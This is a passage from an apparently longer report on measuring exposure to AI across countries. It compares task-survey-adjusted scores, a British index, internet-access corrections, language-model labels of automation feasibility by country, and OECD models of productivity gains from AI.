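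For the United States, the method closely reproduces the original scores, with a correlation of 0.91 across occupation groups. When Lewandowski and colleagues applied their American survey-based scores unchanged to every country, they got much the same national averages as with the Felten scores. The results therefore change because of each country's own survey answers, not because the method uses survey questions instead of abilities.

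The team then applied the American points to workers in 53 countries, using data from PIAAC, STEP and a survey of Chinese cities. They left out farmers everywhere because STEP has no rural sample. For 55 more countries, including India, Brazil and Bangladesh, they had no task survey, so they predicted the scores from national figures such as income, internet use and urbanisation. The equation behind these predictions works well for managers, accounting for 84% of the variation in scores across the surveyed countries, but it accounts for only 25% for elementary occupations such as cleaners, labourers and street vendors.

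Local surveys change the answers that go into the formula, but the points assigned to each answer still come from American data. If people who plan their own work in American offices also tend to need good written comprehension, the formula raises the written comprehension score of a self-employed tailor in Nairobi for planning the day's sewing.

### How much of the gap lies within occupations

With the original Felten scores and local employment weights, average AI exposure among workers in the least developed countries in the sample is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the US average. With local task data, the gap is 0.8. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found a similar result in their 2026 study for the ILO and the World Bank.

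Lewandowski and colleagues also split each country's difference from the United States into the same three parts as in the invented economy. Different tasks within occupations account for 78% of the variance between countries, different occupational structures for 31%, and the interaction for −9%. The interaction is negative because it offsets part of the gap, as in that example. The paper's introduction attributes only 22% to occupational structure, which is the sum of the 31% and the −9%. The interaction could equally be added to the task share, which would make the split 69% to 31%.

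The 78% share of variance also seems hard to reconcile with the first result. If local tasks widen the gap for the poorest countries from 0.5 to 0.8, the added 0.3 is less than two-fifths of the total. Some of the discrepancy arises because only the 0.3 includes the interaction. The 78% also counts differences between countries with similar incomes, which have little to do with the gap between Kenya and the United States. Finally, each gap is in standard deviations of its own measure, so 0.5 and 0.8 may not be fully comparable.

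Seven months earlier, *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), by the same team, put the within-occupation share at about 47% using the same family of surveys. The estimate moved by 30 points between two versions of one paper, so it is not precise enough to use in another calculation, but even the lower figure is far too large to ignore.

The adjustment has the largest effect on the jobs people usually consider most exposed. Among managers, professionals and technicians, exposure rises clearly with national income. Clerical workers have the highest exposure in every income group. High-income countries have 26% of the employment in the study but 59% of the most exposed quarter of workers worldwide. For low- and lower-middle-income countries, the shares are 40% and 17%.

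### Computer use on both sides of the equation

Lewandowski and colleagues ran a separate regression on about 200,000 workers to find out why average exposure differs between countries. The share of workers who use computers in each country and industry accounts for 24% to 45% of the variance. The estimate is near the bottom of that range when the regression includes a national measure of schooling quality, and near the top when it includes an index of digital development. Occupational structure accounts for about 19% of the variance and human capital, mainly education and literacy test scores, for about 17%. The figure for occupations is lower than the 31% above because this regression also holds education and computer use constant, and both correlate with having more office jobs.

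Some of the correlation is arithmetic, because the exposure score already includes computer use and the team calculated each industry's computer use from the same surveys. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that poorer countries are less exposed largely because fewer people there work on computers. The e-mail question helps to predict 31 of the 35 abilities, and a question about programming helps with three. The spreadsheet question is on the list of 18 but predicts none. For the STEP countries and China, whose surveys offer fewer questions, the formula for every ability includes four digital items: e-mail, spreadsheets, programming and any computer use.

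When the published coefficients are weighted by each ability's overlap with AI and added up, using e-mail adds about 1.0 point to the score of a worker in the PIAAC countries, before the final division. Planning one's own activities and solving problems that take half an hour add about 1.2 points each, and no other question adds much more than 0.5. Someone who sends e-mail less than once a month gains as much as someone who sends it every day, so the score mostly separates people who use e-mail at work from people who never do. The share of workers who use it tends to rise with national income.

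Caunedo and colleagues can't settle the matter because they predicted all the STEP tasks from computer use alone. But their predictions correlated strongly with the raw STEP answers for every kind of task except manual work, which suggests that computer use is a fair proxy for the other things office workers do.

It is also reasonable to count e-mail, because language models work on digital text and a person who never sends an e-mail at work probably produces little of it. On that view, the score reflects a real difference between jobs. The cleanest test would be to recalculate the scores without any digital questions and see how much of the gap between 0.5 and 0.8 remains. Lewandowski and colleagues don't report such a test, so it is unclear how much of their result comes from people in poorer countries doing different work and how much comes from them doing similar work without computers.

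### Old answers from city workers

Nine of the ten low- and lower-middle-income countries with survey data were surveyed through STEP, which the World Bank carried out there between 2012 and 2014. The data for most of the rich countries come from PIAAC, so comparing rich and poor countries also means comparing two questionnaires. To see how much this matters, Lewandowski and colleagues scored countries twice, once with the most detailed information available and once with only the information STEP collected. The two sets of national averages had a rank correlation of 0.69, which is low for what should be the same measurement. Some countries' positions therefore depend on which questions the interviewers asked.

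The age of the survey answers also matters, because tasks can change substantially in ten years. In 13 high-income countries with two rounds of PIAAC, average exposure rose between the 2010s and the early 2020s everywhere except Hungary. Rising computer use contributed most to the increase, and changes in the mix of occupations contributed little. Countries that started lower tended to rise faster, and Slovakia and Italy had some of the largest increases. If offices in Vietnam or Ghana have changed in the same way since 2012, their existing scores are too low. That would not necessarily mean the gap with the United States has narrowed, because American scores rose as well.

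City samples probably have the opposite effect and understate the gap between countries, because a rural teacher or shopkeeper is likely to do less computer work than an urban one. Leaving out farmers narrows the measured gap further in countries where most people farm. Kenya is the poorest country in the survey data, and the team did not extend their predictions to poorer countries such as Burundi.

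### Does a low score mean low potential?

A survey of current tasks records how people work with the equipment, training and management they have now. A bookkeeper who works on paper gets a low score for AI exposure partly because she has no computer, but her work consists of classifying payments and adding them up, which AI does well. If her employer bought a laptop, or she photographed her receipts with a phone, most of her job could become exposed within weeks, and her score would rise even though AI had not improved.

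So the adjusted score is a better guide than the American one to what AI could change in workplaces as they are now, but a worse guide to what it could change after some investment. The case for fixed scores depends on this difference. Lewandowski and colleagues themselves describe their regressions as a picture of how tasks are currently distributed, which can't show what would happen if computer use rose.

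AI could also change which tasks a worker takes on. In their review of the theory, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that a technology can make expert skills accessible to more people. A clinic nurse who now refers every difficult case to a distant hospital might handle some of them herself with a diagnostic system. A survey today would not list diagnosis among her tasks, because she can't yet do it. A measure built from existing tasks will miss such gains, which may be largest where experts are scarce. This is a conjecture that the surveys can't test.

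The task-adjusted scores already partly reflect computer use, so a researcher who also deducts for workers without computers will subtract part of the same shortfall twice.

### A British index

Britain is a useful comparison because its economy resembles America's and it has its own task survey. The Skills and Employment Survey asks workers to rate how important each of up to 44 activities is in their job, from "essential" to "not at all important". *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses these ratings to build an exposure index that doesn't need O\*NET.

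They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to rate each of the 44 activities for each of 25 groups of occupations, or 1,100 combinations in all. They gave the model a description of the occupations in Britain, and it estimated the probability that AI would cut the time needed for the activity by at least 25%, compared with the tools people already use. They averaged five estimates for each combination. As in the Eloundou scores, time savings that would need extra software count half. A worker's score is the average over the 44 activities, weighted by how important the worker said each one was.

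The average British job has an exposure score of 0.40. Almost all jobs (94%) have some exposure, but only 13% score 0.5 or higher. IT professionals are near the top at 0.52, and packers and bottlers are at the bottom at 0.12.

The British ranking is close to the American one. The British scores have a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Felten scores, and older occupation-level measures, most of them American, together explain about 82% of the variation in scores between British workers. Some of this agreement may arise because Gemini was probably trained on the American studies, as Henseke and colleagues acknowledge.

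The level of exposure depends much more on the method. Henseke and colleagues had a newer Gemini model apply the original Eloundou instructions to the same British activities, so only the method differed. Average exposure rose from 0.40 to 0.54, even though Eloundou's threshold is stricter and requires a 50% time saving. The rank correlation with the main index was only 0.72. They suggest that the all-or-nothing labels and the lack of information about the occupation push the scores up.

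Local data improved predictions of who uses AI. In the 2023–24 survey, workers one standard deviation higher on the British index were about 12 percentage points more likely to report using AI at work. With that index included, the Felten scores made no statistically detectable contribution. The version based on Eloundou's instructions was also slightly worse than the British index at separating users from non-users. For Britain, American scores are therefore an adequate substitute for ranking occupations, but a British index is somewhat better at identifying users.

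The British results also complicate the claim that tasks within occupations are changing quickly. Average exposure in Britain rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2017 and 2023–24, and nearly all of the rise came from employment growth in exposed occupations. Lewandowski and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but their 13 countries don't include Britain, and they followed most of them over a longer period. The choice of questions may also matter. The British list covers reading, writing and planning but not e-mail, so a worker who moves from paper letters to e-mail scores higher in the PIAAC study but the same in the British one.

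Henseke and colleagues repeated their exercise with the 2023 round of PIAAC in 20 countries. National averages ranged only from 0.42 in Chile to 0.51 in Switzerland. The most exposed jobs scored about the same everywhere, and countries differed mainly in the lower half of the range. Lewandowski and colleagues, by contrast, found the widest differences among managers and professionals. None of the 20 countries is poor, which explains some of the contrast, but the two formulas also differ in how they score workers who do less of every activity. Suppose a manager in one country does half as much reading, writing and planning as a manager in another. The British index depends on the proportions between activities, which are the same for both managers, so they get the same score. The PIAAC formula adds up what each person does, so the first manager scores lower.

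Which formula is more accurate depends on how the first manager spends the rest of the day. If the manager spends it on unlisted work that AI can't do, such as supervising a workshop, the British method overstates exposure. Henseke and colleagues estimate that the 44 activities account for about a third of working hours in Britain, from 17% for machine operators to 46% in sales and customer service. Neither team has estimated that share for a poor country.

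## The case for scoring the same task differently by country

Local task surveys account for differences between the work of accountants in Stockholm and Accra. Some economists would adjust the scores even where the work is identical. For example, software can check a supplier's invoice against the original order in seconds if both documents arrive as files. If the invoice comes on paper, the orders are in a ledger and the internet connection is unreliable, someone would first have to type everything in, and an employer whose clerks earn little may save nothing by using the software. On this view, exposure depends on the place as well as the task, so a single score for the task will be wrong in some countries.

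Economists who prefer fixed scores would call this slow adoption, which they keep separate from exposure. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters in practice if the obstacle is so common that hardly any employer in the country could use AI for the task. To measure how common it is, researchers have counted the exposed workers who have internet access and have asked a language model about conditions in each country.

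### Removing workers who are offline

In *Disruption without Dividend*, Gmyrek and colleagues start from the ILO-NASK scores, reweighted for 135 countries. They then adjust for internet access in 49 countries, which have 43% of the world's workers. China is not among them, because the team had no suitable survey data for it.

Surveys in 32 countries record whether people have internet access. For the other countries, the team predicted it with a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The predictors include each person's age, sex, education, occupation and industry, along with national figures such as income per head, urbanisation and access to electricity. Where the surveys record the answer, the predictions were right for 83% of people. The team then used the probability to split each exposed worker between the online and offline counts, so someone with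 a 30% chance of being online adds 0.3 to the online count and 0.7 to the offline count.

Adjusting for internet access makes a large difference in the poorest countries. In Mali, 12% of workers have exposed jobs, but only 10% of those workers are online, so 1.2% of the workforce could make practical use of AI in their jobs. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them have access. Access can differ just as much between countries within the same occupation. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, so reweighting gives them a similar weight in both countries. But nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau.

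Gmyrek and colleagues treat jobs in the two lower gradients of the ILO-NASK index as open to augmentation. The 49 countries have 441.8 million such jobs, and the workers in 66.9 million of them, or 15%, have no internet access. The true number is probably higher, since many of the poorest countries lack good data.

### Access at home and access at work

That 15% is surprisingly low. *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*, the ILO's announcement of an earlier study with the World Bank, put the share of jobs held back by digital gaps in Latin America and the Caribbean at up to half, or about 17 million. Latin America is far better connected than West Africa, so one would not expect its shortfall to be three times the average of a sample that includes both.

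The two studies probably differ mostly because they measured different things. The Latin American study measured whether people had digital technology at work, while the 2026 paper relied mostly on survey questions about the home. For Latin America and West Africa, it used questions about whether the household has internet. For the PIAAC countries, Gmyrek and colleagues used questions about devices people use outside work, choosing the version that gave almost the same figure for Chile (97.2%) as Chile's own household survey (97.4%). This makes the two kinds of survey consistent as measures of private access, not of access at work. The studies also used different versions of the exposure index, which may explain some of the gap.

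How much this matters depends on the worker. A self-employed trader can use a personal phone for business, so private access is a fair measure. An office clerk who has a smartphone but works with paper files counts as online, although AI can do little with those files. A clerk whose only connection is at the office may count as offline. The first error is probably the more common one in middle-income countries, where phones have spread faster than office computers, so the 15% is best treated as a lower estimate of the jobs held back.

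### Losing work without being online

Most people in jobs open to automation are online, even in poor countries. Fewer than 3% of workers in low-income countries have such jobs, but 13.2% of graduates there do, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may lose jobs to AI before they see its benefits.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Graduates are the best-connected workers in any poor country, and in finance and business services, where exposure is among the highest, nearly a third of workers in low-income countries are offline. A worker's own connection is also an odd measure of the risk of replacement, since an employer can replace a typist who has no internet at home. The risk depends on whether the employer can use AI, and the surveys don't cover employers.

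Sometimes the person who decides whether to use AI for a task is in a different country from the worker. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betai and Chen of a large online marketplace, where clients mainly in rich countries hire freelancers mainly in developing ones. After ChatGPT's launch, outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39% and the total value of contracts by 48%. The drop was sharpest for skills that AI could more easily automate, though the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the whole fall. For a translator in Dhaka with clients in London, conditions in Britain determine whether the work is exposed to AI, so a score adjusted for conditions in Bangladesh would be less accurate than the unadjusted one.

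### Adding task content

Gmyrek and colleagues separately correct for what workers do, using PIAAC and STEP data from 46 countries. They estimate how an occupation's ILO-NASK score varies with four features of the work: computer use, routine manual tasks, analytical tasks and dealing with people. They then replace each occupation's original score with the score predicted from its tasks in each country. If bookkeepers in one country report the mix of tasks that usually goes with shop work, they get roughly the same score as shop workers.

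After this correction, exposure follows national income much more closely. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore move up. The adjusted scores appear only on a chart, so the direction of each country's shift is clearer than its size.

The falls in Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka are weaker evidence than they appear. All three are STEP countries, where the team followed Caunedo and colleagues in inferring other tasks from computer use, so all four features come from the same few survey answers. For Ghana, the correction amounts to a complicated adjustment for how many people use computers at work. The team reports it separately from the correction for internet access, which avoids deducting twice for the same lack of computers.

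Some firmer evidence comes from the seven countries, six in Europe plus Chile, where PIAAC has detailed occupation codes. In occupations with low exposure, workers in Poland use computers less than workers in Belgium, but the difference narrows as exposure rises. This suggests that highly exposed office jobs are fairly similar across richer countries, at least in their equipment.

### Asking a language model about 124 countries

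Internet access is only one local condition. It is of little help in checking land titles if the registry exists only on paper. The *Global Automation Atlas*, by Garg, Crosta and Baier, covers such conditions by having a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, label each of 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries, for a total of about 2.3 million labels.

For every pair, the model receives a short description of the task and the name of the country. Its instructions ask about ordinary workplaces there in 2026, leaving out leading firms and pilot projects. It then chooses one of four levels:

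- 0: technology offers no credible way to reduce the labour needed.
- 1: technology may help, but without materially reducing labour.
- 2: technology could take over a significant part of the task, with people still central.
- 3: technology could take over most of the task.

Levels 2 and 3 count as exposed. The model also records the kind of technology, whether it would replace or assist the worker, and whether AI is central to it. The task list is American for every country, so differences in the scores reflect feasibility rather than the differences in task content that worker surveys measure.

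The model's labels differed between countries for some tasks but not for others. It rated buying and selling securities as highly automatable in Australia but not in Burundi, which lacks electronic markets of any size. It labeled calculating bills and commissions as automatable in both Saudi Arabia and Burundi, since ordinary business software is enough. It rated wound care as having no credible automation in either Greece or Somalia.

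In low-income countries, 43.2% of all task-country pairs count as exposed under the American label but not under the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The ranking of occupations by exposure changes less, with a median correlation with the American ranking of 0.76 in low-income countries and 0.95 in high-income ones. A typical low-income country shares 4.6 of its ten most exposed occupations with the United States, while a typical high-income country shares 7.0.

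A single ranking of occupations, with all the scores raised or lowered by a fixed amount for each country, would still reproduce nearly all of the variation in the scores. Differences between occupations account for 48.8% of it and differences between countries for 43.9%. Only 7.3% comes from particular occupations being unusually exposed or sheltered in particular countries. If the labels are right, American scores applied to poorer countries are wrong mainly in their overall level, although the remaining 7.3% is enough to change which occupations rank highest.

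### Local conditions or general reputation?

The prompt contains no information about wages, machinery, internet access or the state of public records, so anything the model adds about them comes from its training data, which presumably include much more about offices in South Korea than in South Sudan. Its labels could reflect real local conditions, or they could simply be lower for countries that people generally describe as poor.

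The *Atlas* tested the labels against surveys of firms. It fitted a model on all countries but one, predicted the results for the remaining country, and repeated this for each country in turn. The first survey, by the World Bank, measures how sophisticated firms' technology is, from handwritten records to advanced equipment. Country-specific scores predicted it better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries, and the overall error was 12.6% lower. The second source, from the EU's statistical office, gives the share of firms using AI. Adding country-specific scores improved the predictions in 19 of 23 countries and reduced the typical error from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points.

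The first test is easy to pass because fixed industry scores contain no information about countries, so any measure that ranked South Korea above Burkina Faso should have improved on them. The European test is harder because it paired the fixed scores with an index of each country's readiness for AI, and the improvement was smaller. In both tests, the gain came from broad differences. Once the team removed the averages for each country, industry and business function from the World Bank data, the scores explained less than 0.1% of what remained. The labels therefore contain useful information about how advanced a country's firms are, but these surveys provide almost no support for the finer claim that a specific kind of work can be automated in one country but not in another.

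Data on chatbot use point to a similar conclusion, with one exception. Across countries, the exposed share of tasks correlates at 0.885 with overall ChatGPT use, but only at 0.162 after adjusting for income, internet use and region. For Claude, the correlation falls from 0.633 to slightly below zero. The exception is the share of use that is for work, where the adjusted correlations are 0.403 for ChatGPT and 0.469 for Claude. Income and internet use can't easily explain those correlations, so the model's scores probably do reflect something about how people work in different countries.

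The labels also change with the prompt and the model. When the team reworded the instructions, 11% to 16% of a sample of tasks switched between exposed and not exposed. A second language model disagreed with the first on about a quarter of tasks. Both checks used labels that didn't specify a country, so nobody has shown that another model would produce the same contrast between Australia and Burundi. An effect of 43.2% is too large to be noise of this kind, but the 6.7% for high-income countries could be partly noise.

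### Why China comes first

In the *Atlas*, the share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, which ranks above every rich country, including the United States. These national figures are shares of the tasks on the American list, with each task counted equally regardless of how many people do it. China's large farm workforce, which lowers its exposure in reweighted estimates, therefore has no effect on its figure here.

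The measure also covers every kind of automation, including industrial robots and ordinary software, which should favour a country with a lot of modern manufacturing. National scores for physical automation correlate with the use of industrial robots, at 0.69 across 23 European countries, so the model's scores partly reflect where robots are common. The lead may equally come from the large amount of writing about Chinese robotics and AI policy in the model's training data. It is small in any case. High-income countries average about 57%, and a change of wording might easily produce a five-point difference.

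The Atlas covers all automation, so it is easy to misquote in a discussion of AI. Software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program, accounts for more than half of exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. Much of the work that a low-income country could automate in 2026 therefore needs only the kind of software that rich countries installed decades ago. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. Across all tasks, exposed or not, the model marked AI as central in 6% of labels for low-income countries and 43% for high-income ones. The gap for AI alone is about sevenfold, while the gap for automation as a whole, roughly 15% against 57%, is less than fourfold.

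### When wages decide

The model's instructions also tell it to consider cost, because a task that AI can do is not worth automating if a person does it more cheaply. Automation pays when

**wage × hours saved > price of the AI + other costs per task**

The hours saved are net of the time spent checking the result. An invented example shows the effect of wages. Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to process an invoice, and AI reduces this to one minute of checking. Running the AI costs 60 cents per invoice at first. Software, equipment and a connection cost another $400 a year.

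| | High-wage country | Low-wage country |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's pay per hour | $30 | $1.50 |
| Labour saved per invoice | $2.50 | $0.125 |
| Saving after paying for the AI | $1.90 | −$0.475 |
| The same a year later, if AI is 13 times cheaper | $2.45 | $0.08 |
| Invoices a year needed to cover $400, even if the AI were free | 160 | 3,200 |

At the first price, using AI for the task saves money in one country but not in the other, even though the technology and the work are identical. This is the strongest reason for scoring a task differently by country, but it depends on a price that is falling very fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the AI costs less than 5 cents per invoice after a year, and using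 it saves money in both countries before counting the other costs.

The wage gap can be converted into a delay. If wages in one country are R times higher than in another, and the price of AI falls by a factor of g each year, the AI becomes cheap enough in the second country later by

**delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g**

If wages differ 20-fold and the price of running AI falls 13-fold a year, the delay is about 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Even at fivefold, the delay is only 22 months. If exposure scores are meant to stay useful for five or ten years, the price of running AI is a poor reason to lower them for low-wage countries.

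The delay applies separately to each new ability, because the price of a given level of performance falls, while the newest models often cost more to run. The delay also varies by type of work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes earlier price falls as rapid but unequal across tasks. Models that score well on benchmarks may also fail at real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. For tasks like those, lowering the price of the same models would not make replacing a worker worthwhile at any wage, though it could make the models worth using as assistants.

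The other costs don't fall as fast, because laptops and connections get cheaper slowly and someone has to fit the software to local forms and accounts. In the example, even if the AI is free, an office in the low-wage country needs 3,200 invoices a year to cover these costs, 20 times as many as an office in the high-wage country. As AI gets cheaper, low wages therefore rule out fewer tasks entirely and mainly raise the volume an employer needs to make automation worthwhile. A bank in Dhaka may process 3,200 documents in a day, while a small wholesaler nearby may not process that many in a year.

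## The case that sector mix and adoption decide the productivity gain

A bank handles far more documents than a building firm with the same number of staff, so a country with a large financial sector has more work on which AI can save money. Economists who estimate AI's effect on output often accept American task ratings as a starting point, and think a country's gain depends mainly on which industries produce its output and how many of its firms use AI regularly.

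### The OECD's model of the G7

The most detailed version covers the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimate how much AI could add to labour productivity, or output per worker, over ten years. They follow Acemoglu's approach but work through each industry separately:

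**industry's gain = gain per exposed task × share of tasks exposed × rise in adoption**

The gain per task is 30% in every country and industry, the average of the three most precise estimates from experiments that compared people working with and without AI. In an appendix to a later paper, Filippucci and colleagues list seven such studies, with an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the programming studies. They consider 30% cautious, partly because a worker who needs 40% less time per task can do 67% more tasks in an hour. All seven studies tested tools from 2020 to 2023.

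The team measures exposure using the Eloundou task ratings, averaged by industry. In finance, professional services, telecoms, publishing and media, and information technology, AI could speed up about 50% of tasks with 2023 models alone and about 80% with extra software built on them. In farming, mining and construction, the figures are roughly 10% and 30%.

Adoption is the hardest of the three to measure. The team counts only firms that use AI systematically in their core business, so a firm whose staff occasionally use a chatbot to draft e-mails doesn't count. National surveys measure adoption differently, so the team adjusts their results to make them comparable. It then assumes that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. The slow scenario is based on the spread of electricity, the medium one on computers and the internet, and the fast one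 on mobile phones.

The last step is to add up the gains across industries. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), the study of the US economy that the G7 work extends, does this with a model of what industries buy from each other. If AI makes accounting and legal advice cheaper, a carmaker's costs fall even if nothing changes on its assembly line. Adding up the gains by each industry's weight in the economy, following Hulten's theorem, gives a first estimate. The model then lets prices, purchases and employment adjust.

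The table shows the main inputs and results. The adoption figures are ranges for groups of countries, from the slow scenario to the fast one.

| | Share of output from the five most exposed industries | Firms using AI in 2034 (assumed) | Added labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 25% | 30–60% | 0.4–1.3 points |
| Britain | about 23% | 30–60% | 0.4–1.3 points |
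| Germany | about 15% | 30–60% | third in the G7 |
| Italy | about 15% | 15–50% | 0.2–0.8 points |
| Japan | about 15% | 15–50% | 0.2–0.8 points |

Gains in several G7 countries are up to 50% smaller than in the United States and Britain, according to the full paper. These differences are large compared with labour productivity growth across the OECD's member countries, which was 1.2% in 2024 according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment*. The bottom of each range combines slow adoption with the bare language models of 2023, so its picture of the technology is already out of date.

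### When slow industries take more of the spending

Adding up productivity gains across industries is complicated because people change what they buy when prices change. Suppose an economy produces only accounting and haircuts, and each takes half of all spending and half of all workers. AI then doubles each accountant's output but doesn't help hairdressers.

If AI doubles what each accountant can produce, and customers keep spending half their money on accounting and half on haircuts, total output rises by about 41%. But people may not want twice as much accounting. If they want the two services in fixed proportions, a third of the workers can now do all the accounting, and the rest cut hair. Output of both then rises by only 33%. Accounting's share of spending falls from a half to a third, so further improvements in accounting will add less to total output.

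Economists call this drag Baumol's effect, after the economist William Baumol. In the OECD team's model, spending on the fast-improving industry, relative to the slow one, changes by a factor of

**g^(σ − 1)**

where g is how much faster its productivity has grown and σ measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. When σ is below 1, the fast industry's share shrinks. In the example, g is 2 and σ is 0, so relative spending halves.

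Total output would be lower if the workers who left accounting for a slower industry had stayed. If no accountant could become a hairdresser, the number of haircuts would stay the same, nobody would want the extra accounting, and total output wouldn't rise at all. Filippucci and colleagues prove the general result in their appendix. A country where people find it hard to change industry would therefore get less from the same technology.

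According to Filippucci and colleagues, productivity in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, yet the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Their estimates of AI's effect in the United States allow for uneven gains between industries. They first estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly TFP growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) raises the upper figure to 0.9 percentage points, using a model of 65 industries.

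The Bundesbank's *Sectoral structural change and its impact on productivity growth* (2026) notes that productivity has typically grown faster in manufacturing than in services in advanced economies, and that the euro area's long shift towards services has probably held back its productivity growth. AI could partly reverse this, since the industries it helps most are services. Slow productivity growth would then be concentrated in services that depend on physical work, such as restaurants and hairdressing.

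### Changing one thing at a time

The G7 figures combine differences in industry with differences in adoption. A rough calculation for the United States and Italy separates them. It divides each economy into the five highly exposed industries and the rest, and gives the rest the low exposure of farming and construction. This exaggerates the importance of the five industries, because schools, hospitals and shops are more exposed than farms. It also uses the assumed 2034 adoption rate as the rise in adoption, which is close enough because few firms used AI systematically at the start.

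With slow adoption and the models of 2023, the American gain over ten years is

**0.30 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1) × 0.30 = 1.8%**

The other figures replace the American industry shares, the American adoption rate, or both, with Italy's.

| TFP gain over ten years | Slow adoption, 2023 models | Fast adoption, extra software |
|---|---|---|
| American industries and adoption | 1.80% | 7.65% |
| Italian industries, American adoption | 1.44% | 6.75% |
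| American industries, Italian adoption | 0.90% | 6.38% |
| Italian industries and adoption | 0.72% | 5.63% |

If the United States had Italy's mix of industries but kept its own adoption rate, its gain would be 20% smaller in the slow case and 12% smaller in the fast one. If it had Italy's adoption rate but kept its own industries, its gain would be 50% smaller in the slow case and 17% smaller in the fast one. Adoption matters more in both cases, but the difference is much smaller if AI spreads quickly, because Italy then has time to catch up.

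The calculation is crude because it ignores any differences in the rest of the two economies, where Italy may have more of the least exposed industries. It gives a gap between the two countries of 60% in the slow scenario and 26% in the fast one, compared with published gaps of about 50% and 38%.

Germany has roughly the same share of exposed industries as Italy, but its adoption is in the American range. Its gain ranks third, behind the United States and Britain, rather than close to Italy's, which suggests that adoption matters more than the mix of industries. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to all OECD and G20 countries. Using a more careful version of this comparison, it also finds that adoption accounts for more of the differences between countries than industry mix does.

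### How much of the ranking is assumed

Adoption matters more than sector mix but is less certain, because nobody has observed adoption in 2034. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, acknowledge that the differences between G7 countries partly reflect "assumptions about the relative pace of AI adoption". This leads to the objection that a model which assumes Italian firms will adopt AI slowly is hardly evidence that Italy will gain less.

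The OECD team assumes that countries follow the same S-shaped adoption curve but start at different points on it. Suppose 10% of firms in one country and 5% in another use AI systematically today, and both countries are heading for 100%. If the first reaches 50% in ten years, the second will be at 32%. The shape of the curve alone will have widened the gap from 5 percentage points to 18. After another ten years, the figures will be 90% and 81%. A ten-year forecast can therefore compare the two countries when they are furthest apart, and its ranking may be a poor guide to where they end up.

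The three scenarios don't test the ranking, because they speed up or slow down every country together. A country that is behind today stays behind in all of them.

Even the current adoption rates for Britain and Japan are estimates. Their surveys were missing or too different to use, so the team predicted adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and industry mix. Industry mix therefore affects the British and Japanese results twice, through exposure and through adoption. The two countries are near opposite ends of the G7 ranking, and some of the gap between them comes from this prediction.

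The same problem affects the other countries less visibly. Filippucci and colleagues use a single adoption rate for all of a country's industries. If banks adopt AI sooner than factories, a country with many banks will have a high national rate even if its banks and factories adopt AI no sooner than those elsewhere. Some of what the calculation above attributes to adoption may therefore be due to sector mix.

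The assumptions are still better than guesses, because countries that lack skills and digital infrastructure today will probably lack them for some years. The team's adoption forecasts also correlate strongly with the IMF's index of preparedness for AI, although agreement between two forecasts is much weaker evidence than a record of correct ones. The projections are most useful for showing how much a country would gain by adopting AI faster. They are a poor basis for predicting that Italy will grow half a percentage point a year more slowly than the United States.

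### Poorer countries

Both factors vary far more outside the G7. In *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) examine the same three factors for low- and lower-middle-income countries, mostly without a formal model. They find no clear evidence that the gain per task would differ, but exposure would be lower because services make up a much smaller part of these economies and farming a larger one. They estimate that lower exposure alone makes the gain about 40% smaller in low-income countries than in high-income ones, and 25% smaller in lower-middle-income countries.

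The estimate applies American exposure figures to each broad sector. Chaar and colleagues expect true exposure to be even lower, because farms in poor countries rely more on manual labour and employ fewer engineers and managers. The dispute over local tasks therefore still matters for estimates of output.

Adoption could matter much more than exposure. ChatGPT use in low-income countries is about a tenth of that in high-income ones. If systematic use by firms differed as much in ten years, a low-income country would get 6% of a rich country's gain (0.6 × 0.1), compared with 60% if only exposure differed. The main obstacles to adoption are schooling, infrastructure and cost. In low-income countries, 59% of people have no formal schooling, while almost every chatbot user has some. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost about a quarter of average annual income there in 2025, though prices for a given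 level of AI performance have been falling fast. Chaar and colleagues see a young workforce as one clear advantage, but estimate that it would raise adoption by only 5% to 10%.

The IMF has put similar ideas into a model of the whole world economy. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, begin with a productivity gain for a benchmark country and scale it for every other region:

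**region's gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure in the region) ÷ (preparedness × exposure in the benchmark country)**

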